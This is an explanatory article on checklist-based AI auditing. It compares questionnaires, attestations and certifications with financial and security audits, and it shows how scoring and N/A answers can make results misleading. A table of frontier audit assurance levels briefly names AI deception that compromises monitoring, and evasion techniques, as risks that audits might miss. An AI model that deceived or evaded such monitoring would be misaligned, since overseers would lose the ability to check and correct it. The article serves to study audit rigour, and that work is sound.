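# Checklist-based AI auditing: can yes/no compliance questionnaires show whether deployed AI systems are safe?

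## What a checklist-based AI audit is

In a checklist-based AI audit, an organisation fills in a fixed questionnaire about an AI system it has built, bought or deployed. It answers each question, or item, with yes, no or not applicable, and usually has space to add a few lines of free text. A person or software then turns the answers into a score, badge or certificate for outsiders to see. Governments send these questionnaires to their own departments, companies send them to suppliers, and industry bodies publish the results in open registries.

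Checklists appeal partly because they are cheap. Answering a questionnaire takes little besides staff time, while hiring an outside team to test a system and interview the people behind it is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for developers of the most capable AI models, and loosely estimates that the lightest would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A fixed list also lets a buyer compare many suppliers on the same points.

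Most items concern controls, which are safeguards that an organisation says it operates, such as a restriction on who can access customer data or a test that every new model must pass before customers use it. The buyer or regulator usually wants to know whether the system will do harm once it is running, and the answers provide only indirect evidence of that.

### One item, from question to badge

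A hypothetical bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants, and it rejects everyone below a cut-off before a loan officer looks at the file. The bank receives a questionnaire with the item "Do you test the system for bias before release?" Bias here means treating some groups of applicants worse than others without good reason.

Real checklists contain items similar to the bank's, but their wording varies, which affects what a yes can mean. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, tells auditors to look for evidence that someone has analysed whether the system behaves differently for people with different protected characteristics. Another item in the same list covers only whether a testing strategy exists. *Complete the review checklist*, from the Canadian government collaboration site GCcollab, has one item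 on whether the department has undertaken a security assessment and another on whether there is "a plan to regularly review" its privacy work, so a yes reports completed work on security but only an intention on privacy. The bank's item falls between the two, because "Do you test" refers to a habit without specifying the model version, the groups or the test.

The person at the bank who answers the questionnaire may well be a compliance officer who has never opened the model, and who emails the team that built it before ticking yes. Some questionnaires define the answers precisely. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, part of a testing toolkit from Singapore, "yes" means the organisation has implemented the criterion "with documentary evidence", "no" means it has not, and "not applicable" means the criterion is irrelevant to the use in question.

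The respondent adds a remark beside the tick, in a field that questionnaires also label "elaboration", "notes" or "comments". The bank might write, "Fairness testing forms part of our model validation process." Under the Singaporean instructions, anyone who answers yes should describe how the organisation carries out the check "and/or how the evidence has been documented". The bank could therefore name the folder that holds the report without saying what the test measured.

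Checklist-based audits differ in whether they collect documents to support the answers. The UK data protection regulator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists files for an organisation to supply before the auditors arrive, including the outputs of statistical accuracy tests. It also lists vendor checklists and an onboarding questionnaire, so a completed questionnaire can become evidence in a later audit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions. Departments are told only to be ready to provide documents "upon request", so if nobody asks, the answers rest on the department's word.

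The bank's yes is then counted with its other answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, for example, summarizes a fictional company's result as 85 process checks, of which 32 are yes and 29 are no. A total like this leaves out the remark, so the bank's yes would count the same as any other.

Finally, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a service that uses AI to score a company's answers and awards a badge for a passing score. By the Alliance's own account, the badge means that the answers met its benchmarks for qualities such as completeness, but a complete answer can still be false. According to the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, its public registry also carries the documents that each company submitted, so readers can examine those documents as well as the badge.

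At least four different states of affairs at the bank could lie behind that single yes:

- The bank ran a thorough test. Its validation team put several years of past applications through the exact version due for release, compared approvals and mistaken refusals by sex, age and ethnic group, and had the authority to stop the release.
- The bank ran a token test. An analyst compared approval rates for men and women in a few hundred applications, using an earlier version of the model, and filed a one-page note.
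- The bank has a written policy that nobody follows. The policy requires a bias test before every release, but the team was late and skipped it.
- The bank plans a test for next year. It has set aside the money and chosen a supplier, and meanwhile the model is already turning applicants away.

The yes is true only if the bank ran the thorough test. In the other cases it is a false yes, meaning that the control is absent, partial, planned or not working. The people at the bank could all have answered honestly. The analyst believes that the comparison was a test, the compliance officer read the policy and assumed that colleagues follow it, and a manager with a budget line for next year may take "do you test" as a question about the bank's general approach.

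Asking for a document is of limited help, because each version of the bank has one to send: a validation report, a one-page note, a policy, or a project plan. A checker who only confirms that a file exists would pass all four. Reading the files would expose the token test and the plan, but not the unused policy, which looks the same as one in daily use. To catch that, the checker has to ask for the latest test results or talk to the team.

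Better wording and timing close some of the gaps. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires government agencies to conduct performance testing, including for fairness and bias, so a policy about testing would not satisfy it, though a token test might. Departments complete the Canadian tool at the start of the design phase, when most safeguards can only be plans, and again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the results match "the system that was built".

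### Who does the checking

Someone writes a questionnaire, someone answers it, someone may check the answers, and someone reads the result. The writers are typically government offices, industry associations, foundations or a large buyer's own risk team, and they draft items to fit many systems. The people who answer work for the organisation under review. AI Verify is intended for system owners, developers and internal compliance teams, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a team from several disciplines, since one person is unlikely to know about the data, the design and the service. The readers are further removed from the system. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, they are procurement and security teams choosing a supplier, along with customers, partners and regulators.

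The checker's role varies most, and the three main terms in the field differ by who fills it.

In a self-assessment, the organisation answers the questions itself and nobody outside checks the answers. Automated scoring does not add an outside check, because the software works from what the organisation wrote. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore keeps its automated badge at the same level as a plain self-assessment and says that neither involves a third-party audit.

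An attestation is an outside auditor's signed opinion on an organisation's claims about its controls. The SOC 2 reports common among software suppliers are an example. The term comes from accountancy. The Journal of Accountancy describes an attest engagement as one in which an independent practitioner provides assurance on something another party is responsible for. If a bank claims that it tests for bias, the bank remains responsible for that claim, and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on it.

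A certification is a finding by an accredited body that an organisation meets a published standard, such as an ISO management system standard. A body is accredited when another body has assessed its competence as a certifier. A supplier may test and inspect its own product and declare it sound, but it may not certify the product, according to the table of permitted roles in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*.

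Standards bodies use "attestation" for any formal statement that a product or organisation meets its requirements, whoever issues it. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, count a manufacturer's own declaration as an attestation, and certification as the independent kind. Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) reported that NIST advised federal buyers to accept "first-party attestation", a vendor vouching for its own software, in most cases. Accountants would call that a self-assessment. Their usage is more useful for judging evidence because it separates an organisation's claims about itself from an outsider's. If a supplier's website uses the word "attested", it is worth finding out who made the attestation.

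The term "audit" is used just as loosely. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. A self-assessment is not independent and often not evidence-based, but practitioners still call it an audit. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders do not consider even a company's internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

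Audits also differ in how thoroughly the auditor checks. An outside auditor could approve the bank's policy after only reading it. The amount of checking behind a conclusion, from none to repeated independent tests, is its assurance level. Brundage and colleagues define four levels for audits of frontier model developers. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks, take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between documents and practice. At the next level, they spend months, interview staff in several departments and rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and they can detect such a gap in the areas they examine. The same reasoning applies to a bank. The lighter audit would probably miss that staff don't follow the policy, while the more thorough one would probably find it.

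### A control that exists and a system that behaves safely

Suppose the bank did run the thorough test and an outside auditor has confirmed it. The bank's "yes" is then true, but it establishes only that a control exists, although people often take it to mean that the loan model treats applicants fairly. The test may have found a large disparity that the bank decided to accept, or it may have covered sex and age and missed a disparity between ethnic groups.

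Several frameworks distinguish the two claims. *AI Assessments*, by EY, which sells such services, separates performance assessments, which measure the AI system itself, from governance assessments of an organisation's internal structures and conformity assessments against laws and standards. The bank's yes belongs in a governance assessment, while measuring approval rates would require a performance assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has separate criteria for process and outcome. For regulation, the process criterion is whether there is a procedure for developing a compliance plan, and the outcome criterion is whether the system complies. A team could do well on one and badly on the other. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly says that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, demonstrates that "the management system exists".

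Even a line about testing can describe only the process. The summary of the AI Verify Foundation's sample report lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", next to counts of tests that failed to complete or that the user skipped. These counts show whether the tests finished, but not what they found.

A questionnaire can also cover the wrong part of the system. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is safe, even if the manufacturer follows it fully. Similarly, if the bank's model does harm by using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, true answers about passwords and staff training will not reveal the problem.

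Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. One cause is what they call configuration drift, which means changes to the software around a model, such as a relaxed filter or a new data source, that alter its behaviour after the auditors have left. The bank might also raise its cut-off, or a recession might change who applies. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a NIST presentation, asks, "What about assurances next week?" Standards bodies address this problem with repeated checks after the original finding, which they call surveillance. A questionnaire that the bank completes once a year provides no new assurance until the following year.

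Here, a deployed AI system is "safe" if records of its use show few incidents, no unlawful disparity between groups, and no security breach through the AI system. An incident is a recorded event in which the system caused harm or nearly did, such as a software fault that rejects every applicant from one branch for a week. Because near misses count, even a well-run system will have some incidents. Only unlawful disparities count, since approval rates can differ between groups for reasons that the law allows, and where the line falls depends on the country. A breach counts when the attacker gets in through the AI system, for example by extracting other customers' records from the model. Brundage and colleagues treat safety and security as separate properties, but this definition includes both because questionnaires commonly cover both, and a buyer who reads a badge as "safe" is likely to have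 both in mind. All three conditions depend on somebody keeping good records, because a bank that logs no incidents may have a good model or may be failing to record the incidents that occur.

A control is worth asking about because it ought to make these failures rarer. Whether it does is an empirical matter, and the case for checklist-based auditing depends on the evidence on three questions:

1. Are the answers true? When the bank says that it tests for bias, an outsider who goes and looks should find the test.
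2. Do true answers predict fewer failures? Banks that do test should go on to have fewer incidents, unlawful disparities and breaches than banks that do not.
3. Can a reader draw the right conclusion from the answers? A procurement officer with the score, the remark and the badge in hand should be able to tell the thorough test from the policy in the drawer.

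## What AI auditing took from financial and cybersecurity auditing

Accountants have long checked whether an organisation's claims about itself are true. Brundage and colleagues trace modern financial auditing to the nineteenth century, when investors were sending large sums across borders, notably to build American railways. Cybersecurity assessors later applied the accountants' methods to servers and passwords, and AI auditors have borrowed from both. Methods for checking results have proved much harder to transfer to AI than methods for examining an organisation's controls, which transferred fairly easily.

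### How a financial audit works

Suppose the bank with the loan-scoring model publishes accounts that show $400 million in outstanding loans. By publishing that figure, the bank's managers claim that the loans exist, that the list of them is complete, that the bank has the right to collect the money, that the figure reflects what borrowers will probably repay, and that the accounts describe the loans properly. Accountants call these claims assertions.

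Each assertion can fail separately, so each needs its own check. To test whether the loans exist, the auditor starts from ledger entries and looks for the signed contracts behind them, or writes to borrowers to ask what they owe. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor works in reverse, from contracts and payments back to the ledger, because a missing loan will never turn up in a sample drawn from the ledger. Questionnaires about AI likewise can't uncover a model that the bank left off its inventory.

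A bank's auditor draws a sample of loans and recalculates the interest and balance of each from its contract. Auditors also repeat some of the bank's own procedures, which they call re-performance. For example, if the bank says that a supervisor compares every new loan with the borrower's credit limit, the auditor makes the same comparison from the same documents and checks whether the result matches the supervisor's record. The auditor also interviews the supervisor, but under US auditing standards an interview alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A questionnaire that a company fills in about itself provides little more evidence than an interview.

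Most sets of accounts contain small errors, so auditors need a threshold for deciding which errors matter. A misstatement is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. Many auditors start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $2 million for a bank earning $40 million. Suppose the auditor tests $20 million of the bank's $400 million in loans and finds that they are overstated by $60,000, or 0.3%. If the other loans are similar, the total overstatement is about $1.2 million. That is below the threshold, but the sample may be unrepresentative and the true total could be above $2 million, so the auditor would probably test more loans. A much smaller error can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals a theft.

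Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular problem, an adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are misleading, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide. Even an unqualified opinion gives only "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute. Brundage and colleagues note that much of the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but that audits have a weak record of detecting it.

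### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit of controls

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. The consulting meant the firm was auditing work it had helped to design. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can penalise them.

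The act also made listed companies report on their internal controls over financial reporting. These are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison. Managers also publish a yearly assessment of whether the controls are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls.

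The assessment depends on whether there is a material weakness, meaning a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through. A flaw can qualify before anything has gone wrong. For example, if one clerk can both add a supplier to the system and pay it, the company may have a material weakness even if the clerk is honest. Managers who find even one material weakness cannot report that the controls are effective, whereas one no among dozens of yeses can have little effect on a questionnaire score. Companies must publish these weaknesses, so researchers have been able to compare them with later corrections to the accounts.

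An item such as "Do you test the system for bias before release?" belongs to the tradition of auditing controls, because it covers a procedure but not its result. But an auditor who examines a listed company's controls also examines its accounts. If the controls look sound but a sample of account balances contains errors, the auditor learns that the controls missed something. Most AI questionnaires include no comparable check of results.

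### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the cloud registry

When companies began to store their data on other companies' computers, they wanted assurance about their suppliers' security. The accounting profession created SOC 2 to provide it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to include the others. In each report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the managers' claim that their controls meet the criteria.

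The reports come in two types. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. Suppose a supplier has a rule that employees who leave must lose their access within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the rule would work if staff followed it, and whether the supplier had put it in place by that date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor gets a list of everyone who left in that time, picks a sample, and compares each person's last day with the date their account closed. The report describes the tests and any exceptions, so a customer might read that 2 of 25 sampled accounts stayed open too long.

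A Type I-style examination might approve the bank's bias-testing policy even though nobody follows it, especially if the bank had not released a model recently. In a Type II-style examination, the auditor would list the year's releases, look for the test behind each one, and find that some had none.

An audit against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, leads to a certificate rather than an auditor's opinion. The certificate covers an organisation's management system, which is its routine for identifying security risks, dealing with them and checking its own work. The organisation defines the scope, assesses its risks and chooses controls. It records which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it left out the rest. An accredited certifier reviews the documents, interviews staff and inspects records. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance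 audits in between. Two certified companies can run different levels of risk, because each decides how much risk to accept.

The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry combines these instruments with a questionnaire. A cloud supplier reaches Level 1 by answering questions on how its service implements each control in the Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix. Level 2 requires an outside audit, which can be an ISO/IEC 27001 certification, a SOC 2 attestation or, in Greater China, an assessment under the separate C-STAR scheme. Level 2 suppliers also submit the questionnaire, so buyers can compare suppliers' answers across both levels.

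### The same instruments applied to AI

Each of these instruments now has an AI version. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the management-system model of ISO/IEC 27001 to organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, selects controls, and reviews how well these measures work. The standard sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness. In principle, the bank could be certified while its model approved applicants from one ethnic group less often than those from another, provided it had assessed the disparity, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures.

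The registry's AI branch is based on a second catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, from June 2026, contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns these into questions for suppliers. It includes the text of the controls, labels for the relevant life-cycle stage and type of asset (such as data or models), and a section where suppliers justify their answers and provide evidence. One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" An outsider could check the answer quickly against meeting minutes, but a supplier can truthfully answer yes even if the policy it reviews is inadequate.

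A supplier of AI services reaches Level 1 by submitting the AI-CAIQ. The routes to Level 2 are ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2, and each also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed the registry's automated scoring. The ISO/IEC 27001 route lets a company extend an existing security certificate to AI without adopting ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the AI Controls Matrix to add the controls that the ISO standards lack. Two suppliers at Level 2 may therefore have had quite different audits, so a buyer has to look up the route as well as the level.

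SOC 2 is changing too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI systems. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and includes technical tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Assessors repeat these tests every quarter. Desai has a commercial interest, as head of an assessment firm that sells AI assurance, but the offering does test how the system itself behaves, which the older instruments mostly do not.

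### The criterion audit

The most detailed attempt to apply the financial auditor's method to a single AI system comes from BABL AI, an audit firm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor uses a public list of conditions to determine whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The system must meet every condition, and each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to judge from the evidence. Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues all work for the firm, which has used the method commercially since 2022, and they acknowledge that wide adoption of AI audits would be good for its business.

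The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns how the system works and which of the organisation's processes the law concerns, through interviews or a questionnaire.
2. **Submission.** The organisation sends documents for each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more where necessary, and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat the bias calculation.
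4. **Publication.** The auditor publishes a report giving the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The organisation may first correct factual errors.
5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

The third step in Lam and colleagues' process is close to the accountant's re-performance. A questionnaire appears only in the first step, to help the auditor get to know the system, and a self-assessment ends at roughly that point.

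Lam and colleagues leave the bias testing to the organisation. They accept that having auditors run the tests may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they prefer auditors to verify the organisation's own work. This is partly because it costs less where a company has an internal audit team, and partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves. The second reason has some merit, although it also suits a firm that wants to audit many systems.

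Lam and colleagues use New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, to show how an auditor turns a law into a list of criteria. Under the law, the auditor must at least calculate disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The calculation is simple, but it depends on a series of earlier choices, and Lam and colleagues turn each one into a criterion.

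One such choice is what counts as being selected. If 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs through a tool, and 120 men and 100 women get interviews, the interview rates are 60% and 50%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.83. If the employer then hires 20 of the men and 10 of the women, the hiring rates are 10% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.5. Both ratios are correct. The criteria require the organisation to define the positive outcome, justify its choice, and explain any ratio below 0.8. An employer that counted interviews would not have to explain its ratio, so it matters a great deal whether the auditor challenges that definition.

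The full list has 14 criteria, eight of them about the disparate impact analysis. Their sub-criteria require the organisation to justify its dataset, report the uncertainty in its ratios, and give the size and selection rate of any group it left out for being under 2% of the sample. It must also test whether the differences between groups could be due to chance, using one statistical test for samples of 30 or more and another for smaller ones. The bank's token test, which compared men and women in a few hundred applications to an older version of the model, would fail several of these requirements.

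The other six criteria go beyond the law. Three concern governance and require a person or committee to be accountable for bias risks, with defined duties, the influence to change the product, and evidence that they have done the work. The remaining three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates how the tool could be biased. Lam and colleagues reason that a calculation is hard to trust if nobody in the organisation is responsible for it or has thought about where bias might arise.

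A criterion audit can require only as much as the law or standard behind it. Lam and colleagues point out that a tool does not have to pass its audit under Local Law 144. The employer complies if an auditor has audited the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The law also requires no action to reduce any bias the audit finds. Organisations could study the published criteria and game them, although Lam and colleagues do not regard this as an immediate concern.

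### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues take the analogy with finance further for frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They compare a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures to internal controls. Their four proposed levels of assurance for frontier audits extend the accounting scale of "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

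| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system from the outside, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Internal documents, staff in several departments, part of the system's inner workings | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
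| 3: high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year and thought the top two might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They estimated that the second level would cost $1 million or more per audit, and the top two several million dollars a year. They also conceded that first-level work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

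Political commitments to AI auditing have since advanced faster than the standards. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed on dates, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to engage an outside auditor and set up an internal team, both to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce by that date a process for introducing controls, including controls to ensure that models do not access digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies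 will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that its pledges are voluntary and that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. On this account, nothing in the accord's terms would stop a company from hiring a firm that had helped design its controls, which was the problem with Enron's auditor. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due.

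### How far the comparison with accounting holds

Two competent auditors with the same loan contract will calculate the same interest. Parts of an AI audit work this way too, since anyone with the applicants' records and an agreed definition of selection can recalculate an impact ratio exactly. Accounting also involves estimates, such as the value of a bank's loans, which depends on a forecast of how many borrowers will default. But accountants have detailed rules for making and disclosing such forecasts, and they express the result in money, while safety has no comparable unit. The worst behaviour testers find in a model shows only that it can behave at least that badly, as Brundage and colleagues explain, and small differences in the model version or the test method can change the result considerably.

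The criteria are unsettled as well. Brundage and colleagues find none for frontier systems that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to use. Even for hiring tools, where the harm is easier to define, Lam and colleagues say that experts still disagree over how to measure fairness. They also note that AI auditing has no established counterpart to the four audit opinions, so a "pass" may mean different things from different auditors.

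Configuration drift is also less of a problem for accountants. The bank's December accounts still describe December whatever happens in January, but customers who rely on an AI audit want to know about the system they are using today. Accountants can ask whether a change is large enough to be material, but Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on how large a change in an AI system's capabilities should require a new audit. They propose that each audit state the conditions on which its findings depend, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change.

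Financial auditors also have more to lose than AI auditors, because investors can sue them and the PCAOB can penalise them. Lam and colleagues, who compete in the market for AI audits, say that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, and that companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. Legal liability might discourage this, but Brundage and colleagues warn that it could also lead audit firms to turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent check would be most useful. These firms are usually much smaller than the developers they examine, and a lawsuit could cost them many times the fee.

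Defenders of AI auditing reply that financial auditing also began without settled standards. Desai observes that the assurance profession took decades to develop its rules on competence, independence and quality. Sarbanes-Oxley came more than a century after the railway investors, and the PCAOB's inspectors still criticise auditors for ticking boxes. AI auditing's first international management standard dates from 2023, so the field could hardly be further along.

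The reply is strong on criteria, independence and liability, because legislators and professional bodies can create all three. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers set up an equivalent of the PCAOB for AI, though they warn that a body with real enforcement powers could take a long time to build. The reply is weaker on measurement and the pace of change, since another decade of experience will not by itself produce a unit for measuring safety or make developers update their models less often. Finance also improved partly because its failures were hard to miss. Enron's accounts were exposed when the company ran out of money. The bank's loan model could reject good applicants for years without any comparable event, and the bank might never find out unless someone compared the model's decisions across groups.

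## How AI questionnaires are built and scored

The designers of an AI questionnaire decide what each item covers, what counts as a yes, and how the answers combine into a result. A bank could answer two questionnaires honestly and do well on one but badly on the other because of these decisions alone. Several public questionnaires come with rules detailed enough to apply by hand.

### What an item covers

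Every item in Singapore's AI Verify includes an outcome the organisation should aim for, a process for reaching it, and the evidence that would support a yes. It then has boxes for yes, no and N/A, and a column headed "elaboration". AI Verify groups its items under 11 principles, such as fairness, safety and accountability.

The evidence is nearly always a document, even when the item concerns something the company should do. For example, one item covers telling users about incidents, and the evidence for it is a communication plan. A company with an excellent plan could answer yes without ever having told a user about an incident.

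Small changes in wording can also make it easier to answer yes. The June 2023 item on repeatability set a statistical limit on how far the results of repeated runs could differ. In the later version, which also covers generative AI, the results only have to fall within "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". The looser wording suits chatbots, whose answers vary, but it lets an owner set limits so wide that almost any output would pass.

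AI Verify supplements these items with a few technical tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), the sample report for a fictional company, applies them to a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The results would worry a real lender:

- **Explainability.** The model's predictions depended on eight features, including age, gender and race. The advice beside this result covers only whether to share the list with stakeholders.
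- **Robustness.** The model was right 50% of the time on the original data and 26% of the time on slightly altered data. Tossing a coin would also give the right answer half the time.
- **Fairness.** The model's error rates for two gender groups differed by at most four percentage points. The company chooses which characteristics to test, and this test left out race, although the model used it.

The robustness page describes the fall in accuracy as large and suggests remedies, but the summary page leaves this out. The fairness test has no pass mark, and if the company considers a gap acceptable, the report recommends no further action.

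### Adding up the answers

The simplest way to score a questionnaire is to give one point for each yes. USAID's *Checklist for AI Deployment*, which the former US foreign aid agency wrote for governments, works this way. It has six steps with five items each, 30 in total, and takes about 15 minutes to complete.

A government could score 25 out of 30 with no points for risk assessment and mitigation, because that step counts as much as each of the other five. USAID partly guards against this by advising users to reconsider the project if any step scores below five. But someone who sees only the total can't tell where the points were lost. Five of the 30 points depend on the country's policies, such as whether the government has adopted or considered an AI strategy, so every project in that country would get the same score on them.

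Some USAID items consist of several sub-questions, and a yes to half of them earns the point. "Data Quality is ensured" has four, on bias testing, gender-sensitive analysis, accountability and open data. A project with clear accountability and published datasets earns the point even if nobody has tested the data for bias. Another item credits decision-makers for using data. One of its sub-questions is whether there are datasets that nobody has "strategically used", and a yes counts towards the point, which looks like a drafting mistake.

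Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, apply the same kind of sum to a law. Their bank, developed at Australia's national science agency, contains 245 questions drawn from seven frameworks, laws and standards. To show how a company could use it to check compliance with the EU AI Act, they identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems and matched them to questions. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. If Q₁ is the score on the first question and w₁ is its weight, the total is:

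S = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w₂₁Q₂₁

All the weights are 1, so S is simply the number of yeses. (The published formula adds up only ten questions, which must be a slip, since full marks are 21.) The user then chooses a threshold, T, and the total falls into one of three levels:

- **Full compliance:** S = 21
- **Partial compliance:** S is at least T but less than 21
- **Non-compliant:** S is less than T

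Lee and colleagues let the user choose the threshold T, so a company with 15 yes answers is partially compliant if it sets T at 15 but non-compliant if it sets T at 16.

Now suppose that two lenders answer all 21 questions truthfully, and each has one no.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | A detailed technical description of the system | Human oversight, including a way to override or stop the system |
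| Score | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Level, if T is 20 or lower | Partial compliance | Partial compliance |
| If the model starts rejecting good applicants | Staff can step in, but will find it harder to trace the cause | Staff have good documents, but no way to step in |

Both lenders fall short of the Act's requirements, but their applicants face very different risks. Lender A could probably fix its problem with a few weeks of writing, while Lender B has to change how the system works.

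Unequal weights would separate the two lenders. If human oversight counted for 5 points, the maximum would be 25, and Lender A would score 24 and Lender B 20. But someone would have to justify the number 5, and a company could still make up for missing oversight with enough good paperwork. The alternative is to require certain items regardless of the total score, as Lam and colleagues do with every condition in their criterion audit.

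Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and recommend asking for evidence and measurements as well. Their trials mostly support using the questions to start a discussion. In interviews covering eight AI research projects, talking through the questions led people to consider problems they had overlooked, a benefit that did not depend on the score. The head of a drug-discovery project, for example, had not thought about who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories.

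### Items that do not apply

A questionnaire for many kinds of system will contain some items that don't apply to a given system. Lee and colleagues exempt N/A answers from scoring but still require 21 points for full compliance, so an N/A lowers the highest possible score as much as a no does. One of their requirements is that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system. This may not apply to the bank's loan model, which never communicates with applicants. If the bank answers N/A, it can score at most 20, which is "partial compliance" even if it meets every requirement that does apply.

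The obvious solution is to divide the yeses by the number of applicable items. In the AI Verify sample report, 24 of the 85 answers were N/A, and the share of yeses depends on what happens to them:

- With N/A counted, it is 32 out of 85, or 38%.
- With N/A left out, it is 32 out of 61, or 52%.

The report gives the counts but neither percentage. Under "overall completion status", it states that the company "has completed the process checklist", which would also be true if all 85 answers were no.

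The 52% figure is fairer if all 24 N/A items really are irrelevant, but the company decides which items are. Changing ten of its noes to N/A would raise its share from 52% to 63% without any change to the system, and changing all 29 would raise it to 100%. Readers can calculate the share with and without the N/A items and treat the two results as a range. If the yeses are true, and each N/A is either irrelevant or really a no, the correct share is between 38% and 52%.

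The answers in the sample report are placeholders that cycle through yes, no and N/A, so they are not evidence of how real companies respond, but they show that the toolkit can produce a finished report with unexplained N/A answers. The items marked N/A include logging the model's inputs and outputs and monitoring the model after it goes live, both of which seem relevant to a loan model. The only text beside each N/A is "This is a sample elaboration."

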